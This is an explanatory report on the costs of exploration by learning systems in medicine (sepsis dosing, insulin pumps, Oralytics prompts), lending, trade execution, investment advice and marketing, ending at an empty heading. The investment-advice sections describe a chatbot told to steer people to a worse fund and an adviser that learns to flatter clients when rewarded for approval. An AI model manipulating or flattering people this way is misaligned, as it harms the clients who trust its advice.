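*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as an externality, a side effect that one party imposes on another, because it disadvantages the current user to benefit later ones. A person's chance of getting the better treatment can depend heavily on their place in the queue. With the ECMO urn, it was one in two for the first baby and ten in eleven for the tenth.

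A shop's early customers may come back and benefit from what the shop learned from them, but a baby with respiratory failure normally goes through the trial only once. The argument that early users bear losses so that others benefit is therefore strongest when people cannot return and the loss is permanent.

Adaptive rules are meant to reduce the number of patients who get the worse treatment, but they can increase it. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 200-patient trials in which Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one. Other rules can do much better. In *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009), the play-the-winner rule assigned more babies to conventional care than to ECMO in only 114 of 10,000 simulated trials, and a newer rule never did.

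The burden can also fall unevenly between groups. Raghavan and colleagues measure "minority regret", the part of total regret that falls on a minority. They constructed an example, inspired by driving directions, in which a standard upper-confidence-bound method serves two groups. Minority regret stays below a fixed limit, however many users there are, if the method serves only the minority, but grows with the square root of the number of users if it serves everyone. Four times as many users then means about twice the loss. A single policy would have been best for both groups, so the loss comes entirely from how the system learns.

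In a slightly different version of the example, the majority's presence helps the minority. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always give the minority the better of the two results, so an operator cannot solve the problem just by separating or pooling the groups.

But the same paper also proves that if users vary enough for a greedy system to learn well, using one makes the harm to the minority nearly disappear. The proof requires some random variation in every feature the system uses. A news site with millions of varied readers may come close to meeting this requirement, but a hospital that sees three patients a year with a rare condition probably does not.

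Another reply is that the baseline also harms people. The baby who died in the Michigan trial was receiving standard care. At the survival rates in the British trial, conventional care would lead to 27 more deaths per 100 babies than ECMO. Lenders also harm people by mistakenly refusing them loans, and those people may never learn of the mistake.

*what we do* (2014), a blog post about an experiment at Facebook, considers a version of this reply, which is that if there is no "natural" news feed, it shouldn't matter whether a user sees version A or version B. The post argues that it does matter, because of power, deception and autonomy. A company can have good reason to doubt its baseline and still wrong people by experimenting on them in secret.

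The reply also depends on how bad the baseline is. The Michigan doctors expected at least 80% of the babies to die on conventional care, so the babies had much to gain from an unproven treatment. A patient whose drug already controls their illness has little to gain from an experimental dose and could lose a great deal.

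## Medicine: learning which drug, dose or prompt to give

Medical developers have generally given their systems less freedom when mistakes could harm patients more. Systems that advise on dangerous drugs have mostly learned from old records or had a doctor who could overrule them, while those that openly experimented on people decided only whether to send a phone message. The main exception is an insulin pump that sets its own doses. Few harms have been documented, and none was clearly caused by a system experimenting. The gravest danger is that a system will recommend a lethal dose because of a fluke in its data, but this remains hypothetical.

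### Learning sepsis treatment from old records

Sepsis contributed to about 11 million deaths in 2017, a fifth of the world total, according to *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (2023). The same paper notes that doctors disagree about the timing and dose of the two main treatments, which are fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* says that doctors traditionally give fluid until the patient stops improving, then add a vasopressor if shock persists. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

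In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London introduced the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of both treatments and nothing else. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes how it was trained. The researchers took the records of 17,083 sepsis patients from a database of intensive care in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states, each a group of patients in similar condition. For each state, the system estimated from the records which doses led to the best long-term results.

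The AI Clinician therefore did no exploring of its own. Doctors had done it unintentionally, by treating similar patients differently.

The researchers used 80% of the records to develop the system and the rest to check it. The doctors in these records had chosen their doses before the system existed, so none of them had followed its suggestions, though some of their choices happened to match what it would later suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* nevertheless reports that significantly fewer patients died when prescribers "followed" the system's suggestions, and presents this as a sign that such dosing far exceeds the lifetime experience of human doctors.

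Doctors' choices may have matched the system's advice more often for patients who were easier to treat, and those patients would die less often even if the advice were worthless. Similarly, doctors tend to keep vasopressors for sicker patients, so deaths often follow their use even when the drugs help. Doctors had already misjudged ECMO because records made conventional care look deadlier than it was.

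### How a bad dose comes to look good

Even without such distortions, a dose that doctors rarely give can look better than it is. Suppose the standard dose saves 80% of patients in one state, and an unusually high dose saves only 60%. The records contain hundreds of patients on the standard dose but only five on the high one. There is an 8% chance that all five survived. If they did, the high dose has a recorded survival rate of 100%, and a system that compares averages will recommend it. Of every 100 patients who then receive it, 20 more will die than on the standard dose.

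An 8% chance of error might be tolerable for a single comparison, but the system makes many. If each of 750 states had one such dose, it would look perfect by chance in about 58 of them. With four such doses per state, at least one would look perfect in more than 200 states. A system that picks the best-looking dose in each state will pick these doses.

A locked system, which no longer learns, would keep giving the bad advice until someone withdrew it. A greedy learner would eventually correct itself, but at least two patients would have to die on the high dose before that dose's average fell below 80%.

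Requiring more evidence removes most of the flukes. With 50 patients instead of five, a dose that saves 60% has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing to save more than 80%. But doctors seldom give an unusual dose to 50 similar patients, so this requirement would also stop the system from recommending almost anything new.

The numbers in this example are invented, but sepsis records do have such gaps. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* sorted treatments into 25 combinations, using five dose levels each for fluids and vasopressors, and found that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. The remaining 15% of the records are spread over the 20 combinations that include a vasopressor, so each accounts for less than 1% on average. Doctors gave neither treatment about 25% of the time, and every policy the researchers trained chose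 this less often, so the policies would have treated some patients whom doctors did not. That advice may be right, but the records contain little evidence either way.

A doctor who reviews each recommendation might catch a bad one, but only if they recognise that the dose is bad, and doctors have little experience of the doses they rarely give. The 2023 prescribing study used 24 patient scenarios, instead of live patients, to examine how the AI Clinician's advice affects what doctors prescribe. Experts chose half of the scenarios to vary how well the system's doses matched what doctors had actually given. In some, both doses were similar to the doctors', and in others only one was.

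Other uses of AI in sepsis leave more of the decision to the doctor. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes systems that forecast how much fluid a patient will need or whether the patient will respond to it. Neither kind has to learn the best treatment from the results of past treatments.

### Insulin under a doctor's veto

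A glucose sensor can show within hours that an insulin dose was too large, whereas a sepsis patient's survival may stay uncertain for weeks. But the harm can come just as fast, because too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), which can leave a person unconscious. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the trial and error at the start of learning impractical in real patients. Researchers therefore let their systems make early mistakes on simulated patients.

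In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built their own simulator from the records of 12,981 patients at two Shanghai hospitals. One part of their RL-DITR system learned to predict how a patient's blood glucose would respond to insulin. Another part used those predictions to practise choosing doses. The researchers gave it the lowest possible score whenever glucose fell below 3.9 mmol/L, and also penalised it for departing from the doses doctors had given. That second penalty offers some protection against the rare-dose error, because the system will favour an unusual dose only if it predicts a benefit large enough to outweigh the penalty.

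The simulator's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L in one group of test patients and 2.3 mmol/L in another. Both errors are more than a third of the width of the target range, which runs from 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

The team tested the system in stages. First, three specialists set doses for 226 insulin decisions from past patients. RL-DITR's doses differed from theirs by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Next, doctors reviewed its plans for 20 current patients and used those they accepted. After these two stages, the team ran a trial in which the system advised on treating 16 patients for up to five days each.

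In the trial, RL-DITR could change only the insulin dose. The hospital kept other diabetes drugs constant, served standard meals and scheduled no exercise. The trial excluded patients with acute complications or planned surgery. A doctor checked the recommendations twice a day and could reject them.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood glucose (finger-prick tests) | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
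| Time in target range (3.9–10.0 mmol/L) | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Glucose readings were worst on the first day, but the patients had come in with poorly controlled diabetes, so those readings are weak evidence about the system's first doses. The trial had no comparison group, so the improvement doesn't show that RL-DITR did better than doctors would have. When Wang and colleagues planned the trial, they estimated that doctors' own adjustments would lower glucose by about 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11, which is almost exactly what happened with RL-DITR.

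No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if the system caused it in one patient in six, there would be a 5% chance of no cases among 16 patients. Doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten. Some of those rejections may have prevented harm, but doctors may also have rejected harmless doses.

RL-DITR probably did not learn during the trial, because all the training that Wang and colleagues describe took place beforehand. The system responded to each patient's latest readings, but a fixed rule can do that without learning.

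Ying and colleagues (2025) later made the missing comparison in a randomised trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They compared an insulin adviser called iNCDSS with senior endocrinologists in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. According to a 2026 review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, iNCDSS could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 percentage points worse than the endocrinologists to 8.0 points better.

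The researchers had decided in advance to accept a result up to 6 percentage points worse, or about an extra hour and a half a day outside the range, so the system passed. They reported no severe episodes of high or low glucose. This is much better evidence than RL-DITR's trial provided, but it covers only five days of treatment in hospital.

### A pump that adapts by itself

The iLet, an insulin pump from the US company Beta Bionics, works without a doctor approving each dose. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports that it is licensed for people with type 1 diabetes from the age of six. To start the pump, the user enters only a body weight. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* explains that the pump starts from an assumed need of 0.6 units of insulin per kilogram per day, then adapts to the user's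 glucose readings. At mealtimes the user says only whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller, and the pump gradually learns a dose for each.

The manufacturer keeps other parts of the system fixed. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, the user chooses among three glucose targets but cannot order an extra dose. The pump gives about 75% of the estimated insulin for a meal at once and adjusts later doses. It tracks the insulin still active from earlier doses using a fixed model of how quickly insulin acts.

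Body weight gives only a rough first estimate of how much insulin a person needs. A person who weighs 70 kg would start from an assumed 42 units a day, which is 40% too high if they need 30 and 30% too low if they need 60. In the first hours, their safety depends on the pump's sensor and fixed rules, because the pump has not yet learned anything about them.

*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* (2025) combined 13-week trials and found that the pump lowered average glucose and increased time in the target range compared with standard care. But a 13-week average can be good even if glucose control was poor in the first week.

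Another study followed 90 people who switched to the pump after 13 weeks of standard care. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association* reports that one adult had two episodes of severe hypoglycaemia before switching and two afterwards. One child developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, after the part that carries insulin into the body failed. Neither harm clearly resulted from learning, since the adult had just as many severe episodes without the pump and the child's illness followed an equipment fault.

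*Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas* (2018) tested a different adaptive system on 111 simulated patients, starting them on settings that supplied too little insulin. They spent 41% of the first week in the target glucose range. The system improved steadily until about week 12, and by week 24 the figure was 88%. It caused no hypoglycaemia, but too little insulin was the safer starting error because high glucose usually does its damage slowly. An equally large error towards too much insulin could have caused harm on the first night.

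What a pump has learned can also become dangerous when conditions change. Some people use insulin of twice the standard strength. If a pump had settled on 42 units a day and its user refilled it with the stronger insulin, it would deliver 84. *Practical considerations* therefore tells users to erase what the pump has learned and enter half their body weight when they switch. The overdose is hypothetical, but preventing it depends on the user knowing about the problem and remembering to reset the pump.

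Automated insulin pumps may also improve hospital care. ADA Meeting News (2026) reports that patients using them in one hospital trial spent 67.7% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 40.8% for patients on daily injections. The trial tested automated delivery as a whole, so it does not show how much adaptation contributed.

### Oralytics: exploring with reminders

Oralytics explored on participants throughout its trial, but it chose only whether to send them a prompt. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used a phone app for 70 days. The system made its choice twice a day, and the prompts included feedback on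 the person's brushing and news that they had won a small gift. Its reward was brushing quality, measured in seconds, with a deduction for prompts likely to make later ones less effective.

The system used a form of Thompson sampling, but the designers kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0% and 100% so that the system would keep trying both options. Every Sunday, it updated its estimates using data from all participants, because the 140 decisions it made for each person were too few to learn from separately. The trial's US government funding required the team to register the design in advance, so they avoided changing the algorithm during the trial.

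To check whether the system had really learned anything, the team examined 16 situations. For each, they simulated the trial 500 times, assuming prompts had no effect. If the real system's estimates resembled the simulated ones, its apparent discovery was probably luck.

The system had learned that an evening prompt helped participants who had recently brushed for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that morning prompts did not help people who already brushed for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. But a third finding, that morning prompts helped poor brushers, was no stronger than chance would produce. This is the same kind of error as the rare dose with a perfect record. The researchers caught it in testing after the trial, and at worst participants had received some useless messages.

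The benefit to participants is less clear. *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, the official registration, lists a single group, so nobody went without the system for comparison. In simulation, pooling everyone's data increased average brushing by only about a third of a second, though the team considered pooling worthwhile.

The designers fixed the timing of prompts in advance, and that decision may have mattered more than anything the system learned. Participants stated their usual brushing times at the start, and the app scheduled prompts by those times throughout. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the participant had already brushed when the prompt arrived. The system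 could learn whether to send a prompt but not when, so exploration could not have corrected the timing.

In a follow-up trial, the system instead decides at random whether to send each prompt, with a fixed 50% chance, and learns only when to send it. The trial-listing site Decentrialz gives the planned enrolment as 230. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59% of the scheduled times fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with the 49% that would have done so if the app had used the times participants gave. Gullapalli and colleagues also found that the method could do worse than fixed times for people with very irregular habits. Better timing should make prompts more useful, but these early results do not show that people brushed better.

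### When the surrounding software fails

Most of the recorded problems in Oralytics came from faulty software and missing data, and the team had prepared for many of them. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff checked the number of prompts every day against upper and lower limits. The team sorted possible problems into three levels: red for those that harmed participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, yellow for those that stopped the system from learning or personalising, and green for those that needed only documentation.

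The system had fallbacks for yellow problems. Every morning it prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so that a phone that missed an update could use the previous schedule. If the system could not prepare a schedule properly, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent. If data were missing or damaged, it did not use them for learning.

The trial used all three fallbacks:

| Failure | Days | Participants affected each day | What happened instead |
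|---|---|---|---|
| The learning software went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | Phones used the last saved schedule |
| The system could not read its database | 3 | 1 to 5 | Each prompt had a 50% chance |
| App data did not arrive | 8 | 1 | The system left the data out of its learning |

Staff found another failure when they noticed that few participants had prompts scheduled. A separate program had stopped waiting before the learner finished and had sent some phones blank schedules. Engineers fixed the problem the next business day.

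The team classed this as a green problem, apparently because the fault lay outside the learner. But participants who received no prompts had lost the treatment, and the red level was meant to cover such losses. Trella and colleagues report that the learner had caused no red problems as of spring 2024, but this does not mean that every participant received the intended treatment.

A sister trial enrolled 122 participants in 2024 to test MiWaves, an app meant to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis, which also learned when to send prompts. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day, but the learner kept the old list and assigned some people treatments meant for others. The team fixed this within a day. Later, the learner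 crashed twice because the computer running the system was short of memory, and the team added an automatic warning.

Poor record-keeping can make such failures hard to investigate. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment of HeartSteps, the physical activity app, in which step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision. The system used estimates instead and later overwrote them with the real counts, so researchers could no longer reconstruct why it had made some of its choices.

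The documented harm in these apps was missing, mistimed or misdirected messages. The same faults would be far more serious in a system that controlled insulin. A mix-up like the one in MiWaves could give one patient another's dose, and missing records could prevent investigators from finding out why. Choosing at random is an acceptable fallback for a reminder but not for a drug, so a dosing system would need to return to a dose already known to be safe for that patient or hand the decision to a doctor.

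## Finance: learning whom to lend to, what to trade and what to recommend

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) says that a lack of guarantees during learning is a major obstacle in several fields, including finance. Some lenders have explored anyway, approving at random people whom their scoring models would have refused, to find out whether they would repay. Trading researchers have tended to let a learning system adjust an existing schedule of orders rather than create its own. In investment advice, the known faults come mostly from what a system is rewarded or told to do, not from experiments on clients.

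### Lending to people the model would refuse

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). *Profitable Bandits* (2018) argues that this missing information forces lenders to choose between exploration and exploitation.

*Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) sets out the simplest version of the problem, in which the reward is 1 for a repaid loan, −1 for a default and 0 for a refusal. A learner with these rewards would lend to anyone with less than a 50% chance of defaulting. Gains and losses on real loans are less symmetrical. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses figures from the US consumer loan market to base its profit estimates on an average loan of $375 with 17.33% interest. The lender earns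 $65 if the borrower repays and can lose $375 if not. If it recovers nothing from defaulters, it breaks even when about 15% of borrowers default.

Suppose the lender makes 1,000 trial loans on these terms to people its model would refuse, 100 from each of ten groups. Overall, 30% of the borrowers default, but in one group, perhaps self-employed people with irregular income, only 8% do.

| | Loans | Defaults | Interest earned | Principal lost | Result |
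|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best group | 100 | 8 | $5,980 | $3,000 | +$2,980 |
| The other nine groups | 900 | 292 | $39,520 | $109,500 | −$69,980 |
| Whole trial | 1,000 | 300 | $45,500 | $112,500 | −$67,000 |

The trial costs $67,000, but the lender has found a group that earns it about $30 per loan, so it will recover the cost after roughly 2,250 more loans to that group. The discovery could still be luck, because a group that only breaks even would have eight or fewer defaults about 3% of the time, and the lender looked at ten groups.

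A smaller trial of 100 loans would reduce the lender's expected loss to $6,700 and could still show that these applicants are unprofitable as a whole. But it would include only ten loans from each group, too few to identify the good one. The lender can't lose more than it lends, so it can cap its loss in advance by limiting the number and size of the trial loans, though this doesn't cap the harm a default does to the borrower.

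### What lenders found when they experimented

Kozodoi and colleagues had data from such an experiment at Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of them fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans it had approved in the usual way. The random group included people Monedo would have accepted anyway, so the rate among those it would have refused must have been even higher. If Monedo normally accepted 20–40% of applicants, as the paper reports, a rough calculation puts that rate between 73% and 84%. Monedo's model was therefore right about most of the people it would have refused, and the experiment was probably expensive.

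The random loans were valuable as a test. In a simulation by the same researchers, a scoring model checked only against accepted applicants seemed to let through about 1% bad loans, but the true figure among new applicants was 21%. A lender that relied on the 1% estimate could run out of money.

Lenders can also guess how refused applicants would have behaved, which is known as reject inference. This requires no trial loans, but it helps only a little. Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's data to choose the safest-looking 20–40% of applicants. Of those chosen, 23.9% went bad when the model ignored refused applicants, 22.1% with the best method of guessing, and 31.4% when every refused applicant was assumed to default. In the simulation, where the researchers knew the true outcomes, the best method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to the missing data. They could test these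 methods on real applicants only because Monedo had made the random loans.

In April 2018, a phone-based lender in Kenya began approving some rejected applicants at random, to test its scoring model and look for ways to lend more. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, describe such experiments as common practice in consumer credit. They found that the randomly approved borrowers later had 20.8% higher monthly incomes than similar people who were refused, and were 23.5% more likely to have work. But most of the measurements came from people who applied for another loan, so the study would tend to miss people who stopped borrowing after a bad experience. A second analysis used data the lender's app collected automatically and gave similar results for spending and travel, though it missed people who had deleted the app.

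A trial in Nigeria gives better evidence about harm. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, worked with a lender that already routinely ran randomised experiments. Of 46,937 new applicants, the lender approved half whatever their credit score, unless it suspected fraud. The first loan offers ranged from about $3 to $36, and borrowers typically had 28 days to repay, at 15–22% interest a month.

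About three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 of the applicants. Automatic approval had improved people's well-being, mainly by reducing depression, and had no large effect on income or spending. Among those surveyed, 7% of loans ended in default and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. These figures cover both trial and ordinary loans, so they do not show how often the experiment led to a default. The lender charged no late fees, but it barred defaulters from borrowing again.

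An earlier trial in South Africa was more selective. Loan officers first excluded the clearest bad risks, and the trial covered 787 rejected applicants whom the lender considered potentially creditworthy, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. According to J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, lending to them was profitable, but much less profitable than lending to better-rated customers. Borrowers also reported more stress.

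All four lenders made small loans, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether exploration would be acceptable in larger ones. The lender in Nigeria could learn from a first loan of $15 within months, whereas a mortgage lender would have to risk the price of a house and might wait years for the result.

### What a default costs the borrower

A lender can treat a $10 default as the cost of learning who repays, but it may affect the borrower for years. MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019) found that 2.2 million Kenyans had fallen more than 90 days behind on digital loans taken between 2016 and 2018. About half of them owed less than $10. Credit bureaus listed them as defaulters for five years, even if they repaid. Employers and mortgage lenders often ask for proof of a clean record, and clearing one's name cost about $22, a fifth of an average household's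 monthly income. Some lenders also shamed defaulters on social media or phoned their contacts.

The Center for Financial Inclusion, which campaigns for safer financial services, blames exploration for part of the problem. Its article *Its Time to Protect Kenyans from a Digital Lending Laboratory* describes "experimental lending" phases, in which lenders make loans to see who repays and use the results to refine their models. The Center also points out that these models predict whether people will repay, not whether they can afford to. A borrower who skips meals or borrows from a second lender to repay the loan counts as a success. More exploration would not correct this, because the reward does not include the harm to borrowers.

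MicroSave's figures are consistent with lenders losing money early on while they learn whom to lend to. At banks that lent through mobile phone companies, the share of bad loans fell from 27% in 2017 to 6% in 2018, while the number of loans more than doubled. MicroSave suggests better scoring may explain part of the fall. Borrowers may also have learned to value their access to credit, and some of the newest loans may not have had time to go bad.

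Neither source separates trial loans from ordinary ones, so they don't show how many people were blacklisted because a lender was experimenting. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* adds that rigorous studies have not found that digital loans harm the average borrower, although the number of blacklisted Kenyans had reached 3.2 million by 2020. Both can be true, because an average can hide serious harm to a minority.

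### Learning how to place a large order

An investor who wants to sell a large number of shares has to decide how quickly to sell them, a problem known as optimal execution. As *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) notes, placing the whole order at once can move the market and reduce the profit.

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares, and every 10,000 it sells push the price down by 5 cents. If it sells them all at once, the price gradually falls by 50 cents, so the fund gets an average of 25 cents less per share, or $25,000 less in total. If it sells ten lots of 10,000 and the price recovers after each, it loses an average of 2.5 cents per share, or $2,500 in total. But selling slowly is also risky, because the price may fall for other reasons in the meantime.

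A learner can try to beat a fixed trading schedule by responding to market conditions. *Optimal Execution Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits a 2006 study with the first large-scale test of this idea. The study found that the approach could significantly reduce costs. But a learner that has to trade to discover how the market reacts to its own orders could try selling everything at once early on.

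Researchers have dealt with this by limiting what the learner can change. *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss model for optimal trade execution* (2014) starts from a standard formula that weighs the cost of selling quickly against the risk of waiting. The formula gives an order size, and the learner only scales it up or down. In the pension fund example, a learner that could change each order by at most half would never sell more than 15,000 shares at a time. Its largest order would cost about $560, compared with $250 for the standard one and $25,000 for selling everything at once.

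*Imitate then Transcend* (2022) reports that, without such a restriction, a learner that set order sizes directly tended to place extreme orders at the start of the trading period or to settle on a poor strategy of always ordering the maximum. The learner behaved better when it adjusted an existing policy instead.

Restricting the learner also limits what it can find. If the best strategy in some market is to wait until the last hour, a system that can only halve each scheduled order will never try it. That limit may be acceptable, since the scheduled strategy is already fairly good and the pension fund's members would pay for the mistakes.

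These papers describe research designs and do not show how banks restrict any learners that trade with clients' money. The 2014 paper notes that such a system can keep learning while it trades, but firms usually keep secret whether they allow this. A firm whose learner lost money on small experimental orders would have little reason to disclose it, so a lack of public cases would not show that such losses are rare.

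### Knight Capital: fast losses without learning

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of faulty software. The case shows how much damage automated orders can do before anyone stops them, although the software was not a learning system.

According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, Knight had left an old, unused function in the program that sent out its orders. In late July, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders then triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the program sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The SEC found that by the time Knight stopped the program, the firm had unwanted holdings worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

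The orders continued while staff looked for the fault. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had not connected its risk-monitoring tool to the order system, so orders did not stop automatically when the firm exceeded its capital limits. The SEC accused Knight of breaking a rule that required adequate risk controls.

A learner could fail in a similar way if reports of its completed trades arrived late. Like the hospital that waited six months for results, it could repeat a trial many times before seeing the first result. At 1,500 orders a second, it would send 90,000 orders during a one-minute delay. A limit that automatically blocks further orders would contain the loss, whether a bug or an experiment caused it.

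### How an adviser learns to recommend a dangerous investment

Suppose an automated adviser chooses between two products for each client, and its reward is the client's return each month. One is an index fund, which holds shares in a whole market and returns 0.5% every month. The other is riskier. It returns 2% in 19 months out of 20 but loses half its value in the remaining month, so on average it loses 0.6% a month.

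The chance that the first year passes without a crash is 54%. In that case, the riskier product has earned four times as much as the index fund every month, and the adviser will recommend it to everyone. A client who invested $10,000 in it has about $12,700 after a year. If the crash comes the next month, the client is left with $6,300, compared with about $10,700 in the index fund.

Having more clients does not protect the adviser from this mistake, because clients who hold the same product all get the same result, and the crash hits them all together. A hospital's patients, by contrast, give largely separate results. With 1,000 clients in one product, UCB1 would count 12,000 monthly results after a year and treat the product as thoroughly tested, although the evidence covers only 12 months of a single market.

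A rising market hides ordinary risk in the same way. A fund that borrows to double its stake in the market gains roughly 20%, before costs, when the market rises 10%. An adviser that compares returns will prefer it, even though its managers have shown no skill. If the market then falls 30%, the fund loses about 60%. Its investors need a 150% gain to recover, while someone in an ordinary index fund needs 43%.

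Rewarding the adviser for client approval could be even worse, because clients usually give their opinion long before they know how an investment turned out. A client excited about a cryptocurrency may rate an adviser highly for agreeing and poorly for suggesting a savings account, so the system would learn to agree with clients.

None of these errors requires much exploration. Market prices are public, so an adviser needs to experiment mainly to learn how clients respond, such as which wording persuades them to buy. The danger is a reward that ignores risk, which would lead even a perfectly cautious explorer to recommend the wrong product.

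### Tests of AI investment advice

Recent tests have found weaknesses in language models' investment advice. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four GPT models to build portfolios from 20 products for 1,000 invented clients, then measured which facts about the clients predicted the advice. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the predictive weight. Age and investment period mattered much less, and income hardly at all. An older client who described themselves as adventurous might therefore get a portfolio meant for someone with decades to recover from a loss. GPT-5.4, the most capable model tested, weighted the client facts more evenly. Web search made portfolios more diversified, but in three of the four models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

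Language models also show biases about risk and investment products. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT's default answers were moderately aggressive and varied the most, while Llama's were more cautious. A client's exposure to risk can therefore depend partly on which chatbot they ask. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found in 567,000 samples that models favoured particular investment products.

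An operator can also instruct a chatbot to mislead people. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest made no difference. This chatbot was following an instruction, but a learner rewarded for sales could discover the same tactic by itself, and disclosure might not protect its clients.

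Evidence from real accounts is more favourable to AI advice. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied customers of a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Customers who used it moved towards index funds and away from individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. This reduced the expected return they lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios. The study covers only one platform, whose assistant may be better than a general chatbot, but it counts against the idea that AI advice usually pushes people into dangerous investments.

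PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services company that may benefit from doubts about chatbots. The losses were self-reported, and people who lose money in a falling market may blame even reasonable advice.

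Neither the survey nor the tests document a loss caused by a system trying out a product on a client to see what would happen. If advisers begin to learn from clients' results, they will have few ready-made protections. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (November 2026) states that no earlier framework limits the cost of acting on wrong investment advice when results arrive late, and proposes one. It also cites a survey of 84 studies on language models in share investing that had no category for limiting the cost of a model's mistakes.

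## Marketing: learning what to show, offer and bid

An online shop can often see within a week whether a new checkout page loses sales, whereas a mortgage lender may wait years to learn that a loan was a mistake. Each trial costs the shop little, and it can usually undo a bad one by restoring the old page. Companies therefore experiment on customers far more freely than hospitals or banks do. This is reasonable for most individual trials, but some marketing losses are large or hard to reverse, and a system can also learn to profit from harming people.

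### Why companies experiment on customers so often

The standard tool is the A/B test, which randomly shows users either the current version of a page or a changed one and compares the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

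Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors a day, of whom 3% buy something. It shows a new page to 5% of them for a week, and the page cuts sales to those visitors by a tenth. The shop loses 105 of an expected 21,000 sales, or 0.5%, and the visitors who would otherwise have bought something lose very little.

A company's losses from trying new options depend on how often those options turn out to be worse than the current one, whether the company runs an A/B test or lets a learning algorithm shift users between versions.

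### How often new ideas fail

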